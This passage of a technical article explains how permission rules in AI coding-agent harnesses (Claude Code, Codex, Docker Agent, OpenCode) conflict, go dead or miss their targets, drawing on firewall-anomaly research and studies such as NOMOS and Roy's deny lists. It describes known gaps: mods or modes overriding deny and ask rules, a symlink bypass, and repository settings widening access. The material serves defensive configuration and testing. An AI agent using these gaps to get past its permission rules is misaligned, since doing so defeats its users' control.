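| Claude Code, Codex, Zed | The strictest | No, apart from some path patterns in Claude Code | No |
| Docker Agent | A deny rule, then an allow rule, then an ask rule | No | No |
| Copilot CLI | A deny rule beats an allow rule | No | No |
| OpenCode | The last | Yes | Yes, if it comes later |

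This table leaves out a conflict between two Copilot CLI options that control which tools the model can see. `--available-tools` lists the only tools to show, and `--excluded-tools` lists tools to hide. If a user sets both, Copilot CLI ignores `--excluded-tools`, according to GitHub. If a user lists `web_fetch` under `--available-tools`, perhaps in a saved script, and later adds `--excluded-tools='web_fetch'`, the model can still see `web_fetch`. By contrast, `--deny-tool` overrides both `--allow-all` and approvals that the user saved earlier.

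### What deny-overrides fixes and what it costs

Every product in the table except OpenCode uses deny-overrides, meaning a matching deny rule beats any matching allow rule, whatever their order. A reviewer can therefore read the deny list by itself and know that the calls it matches won't run. Under last match, a later allow rule can override a deny rule, so the reviewer also has to read everything below each deny rule.

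The drawback is that an allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. In Anthropic's example, a deny rule for `Bash(aws *)` blocks every command of Amazon's cloud tool, even if an allow rule permits the harmless listing command `aws s3 ls`. In Docker's example, a user's deny rule on `sudo*` overrides an agent's allow rule for `sudo apt update`.

A team that needs the exception has to replace the broad rule with narrower ones, one for each subcommand it wants to block. That replaces a complete block with the kind of list that Chen and Lin found was often incomplete. Claude Code users can avoid this with hooks, which are their own programs that inspect a call before it runs. A user can allow the whole shell and have a hook reject particular commands. The hook can include any exception the user can program, but the user then has to maintain a program instead of a list.

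Claude Code does permit exceptions for file paths, and with these the order of rules matters again. Suppose a deny list contains `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)`. The second rule exempts `sample.env`, while the first still blocks all other files ending in `.env`. If the order is reversed, the exception has no effect. An exception also can't cancel a rule from another settings file or unblock part of a folder when a rule blocks the whole folder.

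Deny-overrides also leaves some rules with no effect. In Claude Code, an allow rule has no effect if ask or deny rules cover all its calls, and an ask rule has no effect if deny rules cover all its calls. In Docker Agent, a broad allow rule can make an ask rule useless. People are more likely to notice an allow rule that has no effect than an ask rule overridden by a broad allow rule, as with rules that lapse after a renaming.

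Other features can change the verdict even where deny rules have priority. In Claude Code, users can install mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks. A mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, but by default the refusal stands if the machine has managed settings or the session uses a Team or Enterprise login. Similarly, when the sandbox is on with its default settings, an ask rule for the whole `Bash` tool doesn't prompt for commands that run inside the sandbox, although a narrower rule, such as one for `git push`, still does.

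### Rules from several settings files

Most agents take their rules from more than one place. A developer has personal settings, a project has its own in the repository, and an organization may impose a third set on both. Similarly, a network packet may have to pass several firewalls in a row, and Al-Shaer and colleagues show that the chain can have anomalies even when each firewall has none.

The upstream firewall is the one nearest the sender, and the downstream firewall is the one nearest the receiver. A downstream rule is shadowed if the upstream firewall blocks traffic that the rule accepts. Traffic is spurious if the upstream firewall lets it through but the downstream one blocks it. Spurious traffic crosses part of the network needlessly and may help someone overload the network.

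A developer's allow rule for a call that the organization denies is the tool-rule equivalent of a shadowed downstream rule. The rule looks correct in the developer's own file, but the harness refuses the call. In Claude Code, the `/permissions` command shows every rule with the file it came from, which makes the conflict easier to find.

Repeating a deny rule in several files is usually harmless. Alfaro, Cuppens and Cuppens-Boulahia (2008), in *Aggregating and Deploying Network Access Control Policies*, note that network administrators sometimes deliberately repeat a rule on a second firewall as a backup. If the second firewall has to apply its copy, something is wrong with the first.

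Merged settings differ from a row of firewalls in how they treat permission. A packet gets through only if every firewall accepts it. With $A_i$ as the set that firewall *i* accepts, the chain accepts

$$A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

When Claude Code merges settings files, an allow rule in any one file is enough as long as no file has a matching ask or deny rule. With $A_i$, $K_i$ and $D_i$ as the calls that match the allow, ask and deny rules of file *i*, the merged rules allow

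$$\Big(\bigcup_i A_i\Big) \setminus \bigcup_i (K_i \cup D_i)$$

Adding a firewall can only shrink the first expression, but adding a file can expand the second. Suppose the organization denies `crm_delete_*`, the developer allows `crm_get_*`, and a repository's settings allow `crm_update_*`. The agent may now update contacts without asking, although neither the organization nor the developer allowed it. Anyone who can edit the repository's settings can therefore expand what the agent may do.

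Claude Code ignores a project's allow rules until the developer has accepted a dialog that lists them. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only add restrictions. An organization can also make its managed settings the only source of permission rules.

Docker Agent merges a user's global rules with those of the agent's author, and a deny rule from either set still applies. OpenCode combines the rules from its configuration files into one list, with global rules after lower-priority configuration and each agent's rules last. The last match wins, so an agent's rule overrides a global one. A global rule that denies `git push` therefore does not block pushes by any agent whose own rules allow `git *`. OpenCode has a separate list of policies for restrictions that other rules must not override. It applies these policies after all the other rules, and they can turn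 a permission into a refusal but never the reverse.

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) propose a merge that works more like firewalls in a row. The owner of the data writes one policy, and whoever builds an agent may write a second. Every call is denied by default, and only the owner's policy can make it eligible to run. The agent's policy can delay or refuse the call but can't grant anything. They prove that, under stated conditions, the result doesn't depend on the order in which rules match, and that adding agent rules never widens what the owner allowed. In the CRM example, the repository's rule for `crm_update_*` would have no effect unless the owner had permitted updates.

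### Testing whether refusals hold

A harness consults more than rules before it runs a call. It may also have a permission mode, hooks, a checking model and a person who answers prompts. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a November 2026 catalogue of 30 design decisions, writes down what should stay true when these layers disagree. The catalogue grew out of building one desktop harness, Crewroom, and manually testing ten others. Three of its statements concern priority:

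| What should always hold | Status in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| The harness decides refusals before it consults the mode, a hook, a checking model or a person | Fails |
| No later layer turns a refusal or an ask rule into permission | Passed its tests |
| A project's allow rules take effect only after a person trusts the folder | Passed its tests |

Joshi built the harness and was its only assessor, and "passed" means only that no test found a counterexample. The catalogue is more useful as a list of things to try. Joshi suggests testing every combination of rule type, mode, hook answer and warning flag, and checking that the strongest refusal takes effect each time. Known failures include an old "always allow" that overrides a newer deny rule, and a project file that widens access through another setting, such as the default mode.

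Two of the products described above would not satisfy the second statement, at least in some configurations. A Claude Code mod can override a deny rule on a personal machine. In Docker Agent, selecting any mode except strict overrides ask rules from a settings file. In autonomous mode, a call to `crm_update_contact` that matches only the ask rule runs without the user's approval.

Docker deliberately lets a user's choice of mode override ask rules in a settings file. Its documentation treats those rules as advice from the agent's author, while ask rules that the user adds during a session always prompt. That seems reasonable when the author is a stranger and the user is careful. But the mode also overrides global ask rules, which the user wrote, so someone who wants a prompt in every mode can't get it from a settings file.

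### How programs find dead rules

The simplest check compares every pair of rules. A list of *n* rules has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so eight rules need 28 comparisons and 90 rules need 4,005. Al-Shaer and colleagues arrange the rules in a tree with one level per field, so rules with overlapping conditions meet on the same branch. In 2005, their program checked 90 rules in about a quarter of a second in the worst case, on a computer that was already old.

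Comparing rules two at a time can miss a rule that never applies because several earlier rules together cover it. Suppose only two tools, `invoice_read` and `invoice_send`, have names that begin with `invoice_`. A first-match list allows the first, denies the second, and then asks about `invoice_*`. The third rule never applies because the first two together match every tool it covers, although neither does so alone.

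Alfaro and colleagues count this as shadowing too, and their method finds it by subtraction. It removes from each rule whatever higher-priority rules already match. What remains for rule $r_i$ is

$$E_i = M(r_i) \setminus \bigcup_{j<i} M(r_j)$$

and the rule is dead if $E_i$ is empty. For the sales team's list in the order 3-2-1, the allow rule takes `crm_get_contact` and the ask rule takes all the other `crm_` tools. Subtracting both from `crm_delete_*` leaves nothing, so the method reports that the deny rule is dead. For Claude Code, a checker would first sort the rules into deny, ask and allow, and then do the same subtraction.

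The method can also replace each rule with what remains after subtracting other rules from it. The new list gives the same verdicts, but its rules don't overlap, so their order no longer matters. However, the list can be harder to read, since each subtraction can split a rule with *p* conditions into as many as *p* pieces.

Whether a rule is dead can depend on which tools exist today. The ask rule for `invoice_*` does nothing now, but it will take effect if the provider adds `invoice_void`. A checker that uses the current list of tools would report the rule as dead, and anyone who deleted it in response would lose a sensible precaution. Checkers should probably report such rules separately from those that no future tool name could trigger.

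Hu, Ahn and Kulkarni, in *FAME*, divide the traffic into segments instead, so that all the packets in a segment match the same rules. The sales team's rules divide tool calls into four segments:

| Segment | Matching rules |
|---|---|
| `crm_delete_*` | 1 and 2 |
| `crm_get_contact` | 2 and 3 |
| Other `crm_` tools | 2 |
| All other tools | None |

A person can check each segment's verdict without working through the order of the rules. The last row shows which calls the rules leave to the harness's default.

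A decision diagram represents the whole list as a graph. Each step tests one part of the packet or call, and the last step gives the verdict. If the program tests the parts in a fixed order and merges identical branches, two lists with the same verdicts produce the same diagram. Comparing diagrams is therefore a convenient way to check that tidying up a list hasn't changed its verdicts. Researchers first used these diagrams with firewalls to speed up packet matching. Al-Shaer and colleagues thought the diagrams were too complex for finding anomalies.

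Many firewall policies are more complicated than a single list, because a rule can jump to another part of the policy or call a group of rules as a subroutine. Zaliva therefore treats the policy as a small program, works out how control can pass between its rules, and uses the logic language Datalog to find rules that no packet can reach. An agent's harness is similarly complicated, because modes and hooks can send a tool call down different paths.

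Cedar Analysis, a tool for the authorization language Cedar, uses a logic solver to answer such questions about a whole policy. According to Millstone and colleagues, it can find conflicting rules, rules with no effect, and policies that deny everything. The analysis needs an accurate formal description of the tools and data that the rules refer to. The prototype they released uses Cedar but has no such description, so it doesn't run the analysis. This may be a common obstacle for agents, since outside providers can change their tools at any time.

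### Checking rules that a model wrote

A team can also have a model write the rules from a policy document and check them before use. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, October 2026) presents a compiler that does this. The compiler splits the document into clauses and has an open-weight model propose rules for them five times. Ordinary code then checks each proposal, and the compiler keeps the rules that most of the five attempts agree on.

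A NOMOS rule blocks a tool either while a condition holds or until one holds. The conditions come from a fixed vocabulary that people prepare in advance. One table lists the tools that can satisfy each condition, and another lists the arguments used to evaluate it.

For a rule with condition *π* that restricts the tools in set *T*, two of the checks are

$$T \leftarrow T \setminus \{t : \text{Reads}(\pi) \neq \emptyset \ \text{and} \ \text{Reads}(\pi) \cap P_t = \emptyset\}$$
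$$T \leftarrow T \setminus \text{Enable}(\pi)$$

where $P_t$ is the set of arguments that tool *t* accepts. The first line drops any tool that lacks the arguments the condition depends on. The second drops any tool that the agent needs in order to satisfy the condition. If no tools remain, the compiler rejects the rule.

The second line deals with a deadlock. One retail policy said to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication, until the customer had been authenticated, so the agent could never have started work.

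Yu and colleagues ran the compiler on two customer-service policies from τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers. The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer.

| Fault | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool that the agent needs to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation for calls that only read | 5 | 0 |
| Reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
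| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Covers all tools, and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| **Total** | **29** | **7** |

The 37% and 13% are shares of proposals, and one misreading may count several times because all the proposals for a policy come from five attempts at the same text. After removing duplicates and proposals with too little agreement, the compiler kept ten airline rules and five retail rules. Without the checks, most of the rules in the final sets could not have worked.

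Most of these faults involve a single rule that doesn't fit the tools it restricts, so they are closer to irrelevance than to shadowing. A larger model made some of the same mistakes. One of its airline rules would have refused every call to all 14 tools, but the gate dropped that rule when loading the file.

With the compiled rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. The airline agent also made fewer state-changing calls in total, 116 instead of 353. These figures measure the whole gate, which also keeps a record of facts from earlier tool results, so they don't isolate the effect of checking the rules.

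An automatically repaired rule can be consistent and safe but still block most of an agent's useful work. When NOMOS compiled rules for a set of Slack tasks, one rule checked an argument that its tool didn't have, so the compiler replaced the condition with a broader one. The number of attacks that ran fell from 15 in 105 to none, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%.

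The deadlock check tests one rule at a time. Two rules can each pass and still block each other if each restricts the tool the agent needs to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and the gate loaded it without reporting a problem.

### Consistent rules that are still wrong

Al-Shaer and colleagues made their program report anomalies without correcting them, because they think the administrator should decide. A narrow rule above a broad one may be a deliberate exception or an outdated rule, and the two look the same in the file.

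A list with no anomalies can also fail to prevent what it was written to prevent. If the sales team's only rule denies `crm_delete_contact`, there is no other rule for it to overlap with, so the list passes every comparison. The agent may still be able to delete a contact by merging it into another one. Millstone and colleagues likewise note that Cedar Analysis doesn't cover what an organization intended, so a person still has to choose the right limits.

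A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. During the development of NOMOS, the model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. The rule passed the static checks because it fitted its tool, could take effect and contradicted no other rule.

Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent that had worked without the gate. In conversations where that agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition on another tool, which restores a suspended phone line, would have refused none of 44 calls, so they kept it there. Replaying old calls works well for finding rules that block too much, but it helps less with deny rules that block too little, because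 the recordings may not contain the dangerous call.

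## How often people write filtering rules that do not do what they meant

A model wrote the telecom rule that blocked payment requests at the only time an agent should send them. People write rules like that too. Most figures on how often they do are for firewalls, because companies kept long lists of firewall rules for years before anyone wrote such lists for AI agents.

### Two surveys of company firewalls

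Companies seldom show outsiders their firewall rules, because an attacker could use them to learn what gets through. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University had unusual access as a co-founder of AlgoSec, which sells software for analysing firewalls. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), he examined 37 rule sets from Check Point firewalls, averaging 144 rules each. In *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010), he examined another 84, including 30 from Cisco firewalls.

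Wool did not know what each company wanted its firewall to do, so both surveys counted only violations of widely accepted security guidelines. The 2004 survey covered 12 kinds of error, such as letting any type of traffic in from outside, or managing the firewall over an unencrypted connection. A company may have chosen some of these on purpose, and the count misses rules that broke only the company's own policy. The surveys therefore measure bad configuration, which only approximates how often rules differ from what their writers meant.

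Nine of the 12 kinds of error appeared in more than half of the firewalls in 2004, and only one firewall had just one error. For the later survey, Wool chose 36 kinds of error that apply to both vendors' firewalls. More than 60% of the firewalls in that survey had a rule allowing any service to any destination, and 42% let in Microsoft file-sharing services that internet worms had exploited.

| | 2004 survey | 2010 survey |
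|---|---|---|
| Rule sets | 37 Check Point | 54 Check Point, 30 Cisco PIX |
| Years of collection | 2000–2001 | 2003–2005 |
| Kinds of error | 12 | 36 |
| Expected errors | $\ln(RC) + 1.5$ | $8\log_{10}(FC) - 10$ |
| Newer software | 7.17 errors on average, against 9.63 for older versions | No significant difference |

*RC* and *FC* are Wool's measures of how complex a firewall is. The first adds the number of rules, the number of objects (named addresses and groups of addresses) and the number of pairs among the firewall's *i* network interfaces:

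$$RC = \text{rules} + \text{objects} + \frac{i(i-1)}{2}$$

This doesn't work for Cisco's firewalls, which keep a separate rule list for each interface and, in the versions Wool studied, had no separate database of objects. Wool also thought it gave interfaces too little weight. The second measure has one formula for each vendor:

$$FC_{\text{Check Point}} = (\text{rules} \times i) + \text{objects}, \qquad FC_{\text{Cisco}} = \text{lines in the file} - 50$$

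The 50 lines are standard text that has little to do with filtering. A Check Point firewall with 100 rules, 500 objects and 4 interfaces has an *RC* of 606 and an *FC* of 900. With 12 interfaces, *RC* rises only to 666, while *FC* nearly doubles to 1,700. The expected number of errors under the second formula rises from about 14 to about 16.

A firewall ten times as complex had about 2.3 more of the 12 listed kinds of error in the first survey and 8 more of the 36 in the second, or about a fifth of each list. In eWeek, Wool reported that 75% of the most complex firewalls had at least 20 errors. A simple rule set did not guarantee few errors. In the 2004 survey, every firewall with three errors or fewer had an *RC* below 100, but two others below 100 had six or more.

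Wool concludes that complex rule sets are too hard for administrators to manage. That may be true, but the correlation between complexity and errors would appear even if everyone wrote every rule with equal care. Each kind of error counts once per firewall, however many rules contain it, and a longer list is more likely to include each kind. Wool advises giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. By the 2010 formula, a firewall with an *FC* of 1,000 has about 14 errors, while two with an *FC* of 500 have about 23 in total. Splitting would therefore increase the number of errors, but each would expose a smaller network, which is the better argument for it.

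The result about software versions seems more useful for agents. In version 4.1, Check Point changed default settings and added a set-up wizard, which could have prevented five of the 12 kinds of error. The average number of errors fell by only about two and a half, most likely because the changes helped people who started a new rule set, while upgrades kept the old rules. The 2010 survey counted only errors in rules people wrote themselves, and newer versions had no fewer of these because the way people wrote rules had not changed.

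Both samples came from organizations that had paid for an audit or bought AlgoSec's software, so neither was random. Wool notes in the technical report *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009) that some of these organizations apparently felt their rules had become too complex to manage without the software. Wool also had a commercial interest in the finding. The error rates are therefore probably too high for firewalls in general, but the criteria are explicit enough for someone else to repeat the count.

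*What Do Firewalls Protect?* (Peisert, Bishop and Marzullo, 2010) points to a different kind of gap in a larger sample. It compared 794 firewall rule sets from small and medium-sized organizations with the ports (numbers that direct traffic to particular services) that attackers had tried most often over 21 months. More than 80% of the rule sets blocked each of the 20 most commonly blocked ports, which include those for web pages, mail and remote login. But fewer than 3% blocked the most attacked port, which a Microsoft database uses, and fewer than 3% blocked each of at least six others in the top ten. The figures seem to count explicit blocking rules, so they may understate the protection on firewalls that refuse unlisted traffic by default. Still, the pattern resembles that of the agent blocklists on GitHub, which also covered well-known commands better than obscure ones.

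### Experiments with people who write rules

Researchers can't tell a mistake from a deliberate choice in a survey, but in an experiment they can give everyone the same policy to implement. Al-Shaer and colleagues asked 12 network administrators to write rules for two written policies, one for a single firewall and one for a network with three firewalls. They ran their checker on the answers and counted anomalies, such as shadowed or redundant rules, as a share of all rules.

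| Administrator's experience | One firewall, about 40 rules | Three firewalls, about 90 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 8% | 18% |
| Intermediate | 13% | 26% |
| Beginner | 27% | 39% |

An expert thus produced about three anomalies in a list of 40 rules, and a beginner about 35 in a list of 90. The exact percentages mean little with only 12 people across three levels of experience, but the rate rose at each lower level and with the number of firewalls. The rates don't measure how much traffic the firewalls would have handled wrongly. They include redundant rules, which were among the most common anomalies but don't change what gets allowed or blocked, and they leave out rules that an administrator forgot to write, which the checker could not detect.

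(Administrators themselves report even more trouble. About 85% of 100 who answered a firewall vendor's poll said that half of their rule changes later needed fixing, according to Network Computing's *Half Of Firewall Rules Configured Improperly, Survey Says* (2011).)

The closest comparable study of agents had people write much simpler rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions that a model had not approved. The third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing,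 deleting, and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules stopped the smallest share of excessive actions, at 40%, compared with 60% in the group that decided everything and 54% in the group with the model. After adjustment, they were 20 percentage points behind the group that decided everything (95% interval 8 to 32). They were 14.5 points behind the group with the model, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

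The rules did what they were supposed to do, but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision to them each time. When asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that ran were permitted by an "allow" rule. It isn't clear why people who had written rules approved more, but perhaps they felt that the rules had already taken care of the dangerous cases. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, because three of the four categories mixed actions the user needed with actions nobody had requested, and a "never" rule would have stopped both.

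Yan recruited some participants only for the third group after random assignment had ended, and the simulated day involved no real losses. But the study shows that a person can write a rule, feel in control and get less protection than from plain prompts. Participants in all three groups rated their control about equally high.

### Agent rules that miss their target

Yan's participants had only four categories and three choices, so they could hardly write a rule incorrectly. A coding agent's rule format allows many more mistakes. The table lists some that can be inferred from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code.

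| Rule | What the author meant | What the rule does | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny `Grep(docs/**)` | Keep the search tool out of the `docs` folder | Nothing, because Claude Code never compares a search with it | None mentioned |
| Deny `Read(/secrets/**)`, in the user's personal settings | Protect the `secrets` folder of every project | Protects a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude` | None mentioned |
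| Ask about `Agent(model:*)` | Ask before any subagent starts, whatever its model | Asks only if the call specifies a model | None mentioned |
| Deny `mcp__crm__export(format:csv)`, in a settings file | Block one kind of export | Nothing, because Claude Code skips the rule when it loads the file | A dialog at the start of an interactive session, and an entry in the output of `claude doctor` |
| Deny `Bash(command:rm *)` | Block a deletion command | Nothing, because Claude Code ignores the rule | A message at startup |

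The first mistake is easy to make because the rule looks like any other path rule. Claude Code checks file permissions only against rules for `Read` and `Edit`, so the rule should have been `Read(docs/**)`. Similarly, `Write(docs/**)` should be `Edit(docs/**)`. Claude Code could presumably warn about such rules, since no call can match them.

In the second case, the person who wrote the rule probably expected a leading slash to mean the root of the disk, as it does in other programs, or copied the rule from a project. In Claude Code, a path with a single leading slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. In a project's settings, `Read(/secrets/**)` protects that project's `secrets` folder. If someone copies the line into their personal settings to cover all their projects, it won't protect the `secrets` folder in any of them. A path from the root of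 the disk must begin with two slashes, and a path from the user's home folder must begin with `~/`.

The third rule fails when a call omits the parameter, because a star matches only a value that is present. A bare `Agent` rule would catch every call. The same kind of rule can also miss a value that is present, because Claude Code compares the rule with the exact text the model sent. `Agent(model:opus)` matches the short name `opus` but not the full identifier of the same model. A harness can't easily warn about this or about the slash, because some users want exactly what those rules do.

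Claude Code does report the fourth mistake, but only when someone starts an interactive session or runs the diagnostic command. A team that runs the agent from scripts could miss the mistake for a long time.

Like rules that stop working after a rename, most of these errors do more damage in a deny list than in an allow list. Claude Code also ignores `.claudeignore` files entirely, so listing a path there does not protect it.

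Sometimes a user writes the right rule but the harness applies it wrongly. Before version 1.0.120, Claude Code could bypass a deny rule by opening the protected file through a symbolic link, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025). Anthropic could fix that for everyone with an update, but a vendor can't fix a misplaced slash in a rule that way because it doesn't know which folder the user meant.

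Long lists also develop gaps through ordinary maintenance. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a research project at the University of Iowa in which Claude Code works on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent must not read certain unpublished models, so Roy kept a deny list for one folder and one file. In five weeks and four revisions, the list grew from 14 rules to 586. The first three revisions added 118, 13 and 4 new command names. The fourth added 30 rules but no new names, after Roy found 15 commands that the list blocked for the folder but not for the file.

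Every command involved in those 15 gaps was already in the list, so unfamiliar commands were not the cause. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each target, and nothing compared the two lists. Roy now generates all the rules from one inventory of targets. Claude Code's rule format cannot express that two targets need the same protection, so whoever writes the rules has to enforce that outside the file.

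Rashidi points out that people writing rules under time pressure may also grant broader permissions than they intended, because narrower ones take more work to write.

### Rules that stop more than the author meant

Roy also searched the project's session records and found that Claude Code had refused commands 64 times over seven weeks of ordinary work in June and July 2026. In 54 of those cases, the agent had joined several commands into one line, and Claude Code refused the whole line because only one of them had triggered a rule.

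Most of these lines had one of two forms. In one, the agent copied files from another machine in the middle of other work, which broke a rule restricting it to a single remote folder. In the other, the agent deleted an old build folder before reconfiguring and recompiling the program. A rule against destructive commands blocked both the deletion and the harmless steps after it.

Roy sorted the 64 refusals by the rule behind them. Limits on where the agent could work caused 28, the rule against destructive commands caused 26, and five came from deliberate tests. Only four were classed as involving the protected files, though more may have, because Roy used that category only when no earlier one fitted. The remaining refusal fitted no category. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files, so the project's other rules caused nearly all the friction.

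Not all of the 54 were errors. When a chain contains one forbidden step, running the rest without it may do something nobody wanted, such as compiling new code on top of an old build. Refusing the whole chain is safer, and the agent can resend the harmless commands separately. The rule against deletion is a better example of a mistake, because it could not distinguish a build folder, which the next step recreates, from irreplaceable work.

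The records are not enough to calculate a rate, because Roy does not report how many commands the agent ran in total, counts each repeated attempt as a new refusal, and leaves out refusals of the built-in file tools. They also cover only one person on one project, so they are weak evidence of how often other teams have this problem.

### How far the firewall figures apply to agents

A basic firewall rule tests five fields of a packet: the protocol, two addresses and two ports. In IPv4, the standard when Wool collected the data, these fields have 8, 32, 32, 16 and 16 bits, which allows $2^{104}$ combinations. That is far too many to try one by one, but the set is finite and has a fixed structure, so a program can calculate exactly which packets a rule matches. By contrast, a shell command can be text of almost any length, and the set of tool names changes whenever a provider publishes an update.

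The values in firewall rules also have agreed meanings. Port 23 is the standard port for Telnet, a remote-login service, so Wool could count it as an error when a firewall let that traffic in from outside. Tool names have no such standard, so an auditor of agent rules can't tell from the name `export_report` whether the tool saves a file to the user's disk or emails it to a customer.

In Yan's study, three people recorded what each of 120 MCP tools can do, based on its name, description and inputs. A program that looked for action words in the names and descriptions found the complete set of actions for 43% of the tools, while a language model found it for 72.5%. Yan then used the model's labels to simulate rules that each banned one type of action, and the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have blocked. Yan had picked many of the tools because they were ambiguous, so the results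 for ordinary tools should be better.

Name-based tool blocklists differ from firewalls only in degree, because a port is also just a label. Peisert and colleagues note that most of the known weaknesses on the standard web port are in scripts and applications that run behind the web server. Organizations can't close the port because they need it to offer their services. Deciding whether an agent may use a shell presents much the same problem.

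Wool's formulas clearly don't apply to agent blocklists. For a list with a complexity of 8, the 2010 formula predicts minus three errors, yet most of the short lists on GitHub had gaps. The finding on defaults probably does apply. When a vendor improves the defaults for new settings files, existing files keep their old rules, including any that never worked.

Agent rules may well go wrong more often than firewall rules of the same length, though this is only a guess. A port must be a number from 0 to 65,535, so firewall software can reject an impossible value, but nearly any text is a valid pattern in an agent rule. The people who write agent rules are also mostly programmers who do it alongside their main work, whereas Al-Shaer and colleagues tested people whose job is to run networks.

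### Testing a rule file

Programmers check code by running it on sample inputs with known answers, and the same method works for permission rules. OpenAI has built it into Codex. An author can list commands that a rule should match and commands that it should not, and Codex checks both when it loads the file, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. A rule against publishing changes could look like this:

```python
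prefix_rule(
    pattern = ["git", "push"],
    decision = "forbidden",
    match = ["git push origin main"],
    not_match = ["git pull", "git stash push"],
)
```

The last sample is a harmless command that sets work aside locally. If the author later loosened the pattern to match the word "push" anywhere, this sample would expose the error. These samples test one pattern at a time. To see the final verdict when several rules match a command, the author can run `codex execpolicy check`, which reports the strictest decision and the matching rules.

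A useful set of tests has at least one call that each deny rule should stop and one similar call that should run. The mistakes above suggest some others for Claude Code:

| Sample call | Expected verdict | What another verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Search the `docs` folder | Refuse | The path rule names a tool that doesn't use it |
| Read a dummy file in a project's `secrets` folder | Refuse | The path starts somewhere else |
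| Start a subagent without choosing a model | Ask | The rule depends on a parameter that the call omits |
| Export contacts in the forbidden format | Refuse | The harness skipped the rule |
| Delete the old build folder and compile again | Run | A broad deny rule stops routine work |

Whoever writes the rules should try these calls in the harness itself, because a program that only reads the settings file would not have found the fault with symbolic links. The tests should use dummy files, because if a rule fails on a real file, the test sends the protected text to the model. Roy ran two trial reads against a decoy folder, and the rules refused both.

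When a list protects several targets from the same commands, a short script can test every combination. Roy's list had 145 command names and two targets, and testing all 290 pairs would have found the 15 gaps at once. The tests are worth rerunning after updating the harness, adding a server, or moving a rule between settings files.

These tests find rules that don't do what their author meant, but they cover only the calls somebody thought to include. If a command is missing from both the list and the tests, the file still passes. Finding such commands takes a search like Chen and Lin's.

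## Whether listing what is allowed works better than listing what is blocked

A dangerous command missing from a blocklist will run, whereas a useful command missing from an allowlist leaves the agent stuck if the harness refuses everything unlisted, and the user soon notices. For this reason, security engineers have argued for decades that a system should list what it permits and refuse the rest.

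### The case for refusing by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued for listing what is allowed rather than what is blocked. Under their design principle of "fail-safe defaults", which they trace to E. Glaser in 1965, nobody has access to anything by default, and the rules describe when to grant it. Levchenko (2017) excerpts the paper in *Principles*, for a university course on computer security.

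They argue that the designers of a large system won't think carefully about every object, and that refusing access is safer for the ones they neglect. They also argue that people quickly notice a faulty mechanism for granting access, because it tends to refuse somebody who should get in, whereas a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let somebody in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The sales team's deny rule for `delete_contact` failed in this second way when the provider renamed the tool.

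The argument about mistakes applies only to allow rules that are too narrow. An allow rule that is too broad silently permits extra calls, just like a deny rule that fails to match the calls it was meant to block.

Thirty years later, the firewall designer Marcus Ranum made the same case more bluntly in *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005). The first idea on his list is "Default Permit". Early network managers blocked a few risky services, such as incoming file transfers, and let all other traffic through. Whenever someone found a weakness in another service, the managers had to decide whether to block that too, and an attacker might use it first. The second idea is "Enumerating Badness", which means listing everything harmful. That was manageable when there were about 15 well-known ways into a network. By 2005, a typical antivirus program recognized more than 75,000 viruses,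 while Ranum's own computer had about 30 legitimate applications. A list of those 30 applications is easier to maintain because it doesn't grow when somebody writes a new virus.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* recommend that firewalls generally block all inbound and outbound traffic that the policy does not expressly permit. The reason given is that computers, networks, protocols and applications keep changing. This applies at least as well to agents, whose providers often add and revise tools. An allowlist still needs upkeep, and *Protecting Information Systems with Firewalls* (Radack, 2009) advises changing the rules when an organization adds an application. But the organization updates its list when its own needs change, rather than whenever an attacker finds something new.

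An agent's tools are harder to sort than the programs on Ranum's computer. No user needs a virus, so harmful and useful programs on his computer form separate lists. An agent's shell belongs on both lists, as do most commands that can read a file. An allowlist of such tools may be short, but it permits their harmful uses along with the rest.

One of Ranum's examples is closer to what an agent needs because it lists permitted requests, not just permitted programs. A client with a banking website wanted its equipment to recognize known attacks and divert them. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed web address instead, and to send all other requests to a locked-down server. In Claude Code, the nearest equivalent is a rule without a wildcard, which allows one exact command.

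### What it costs to list everything an agent needs

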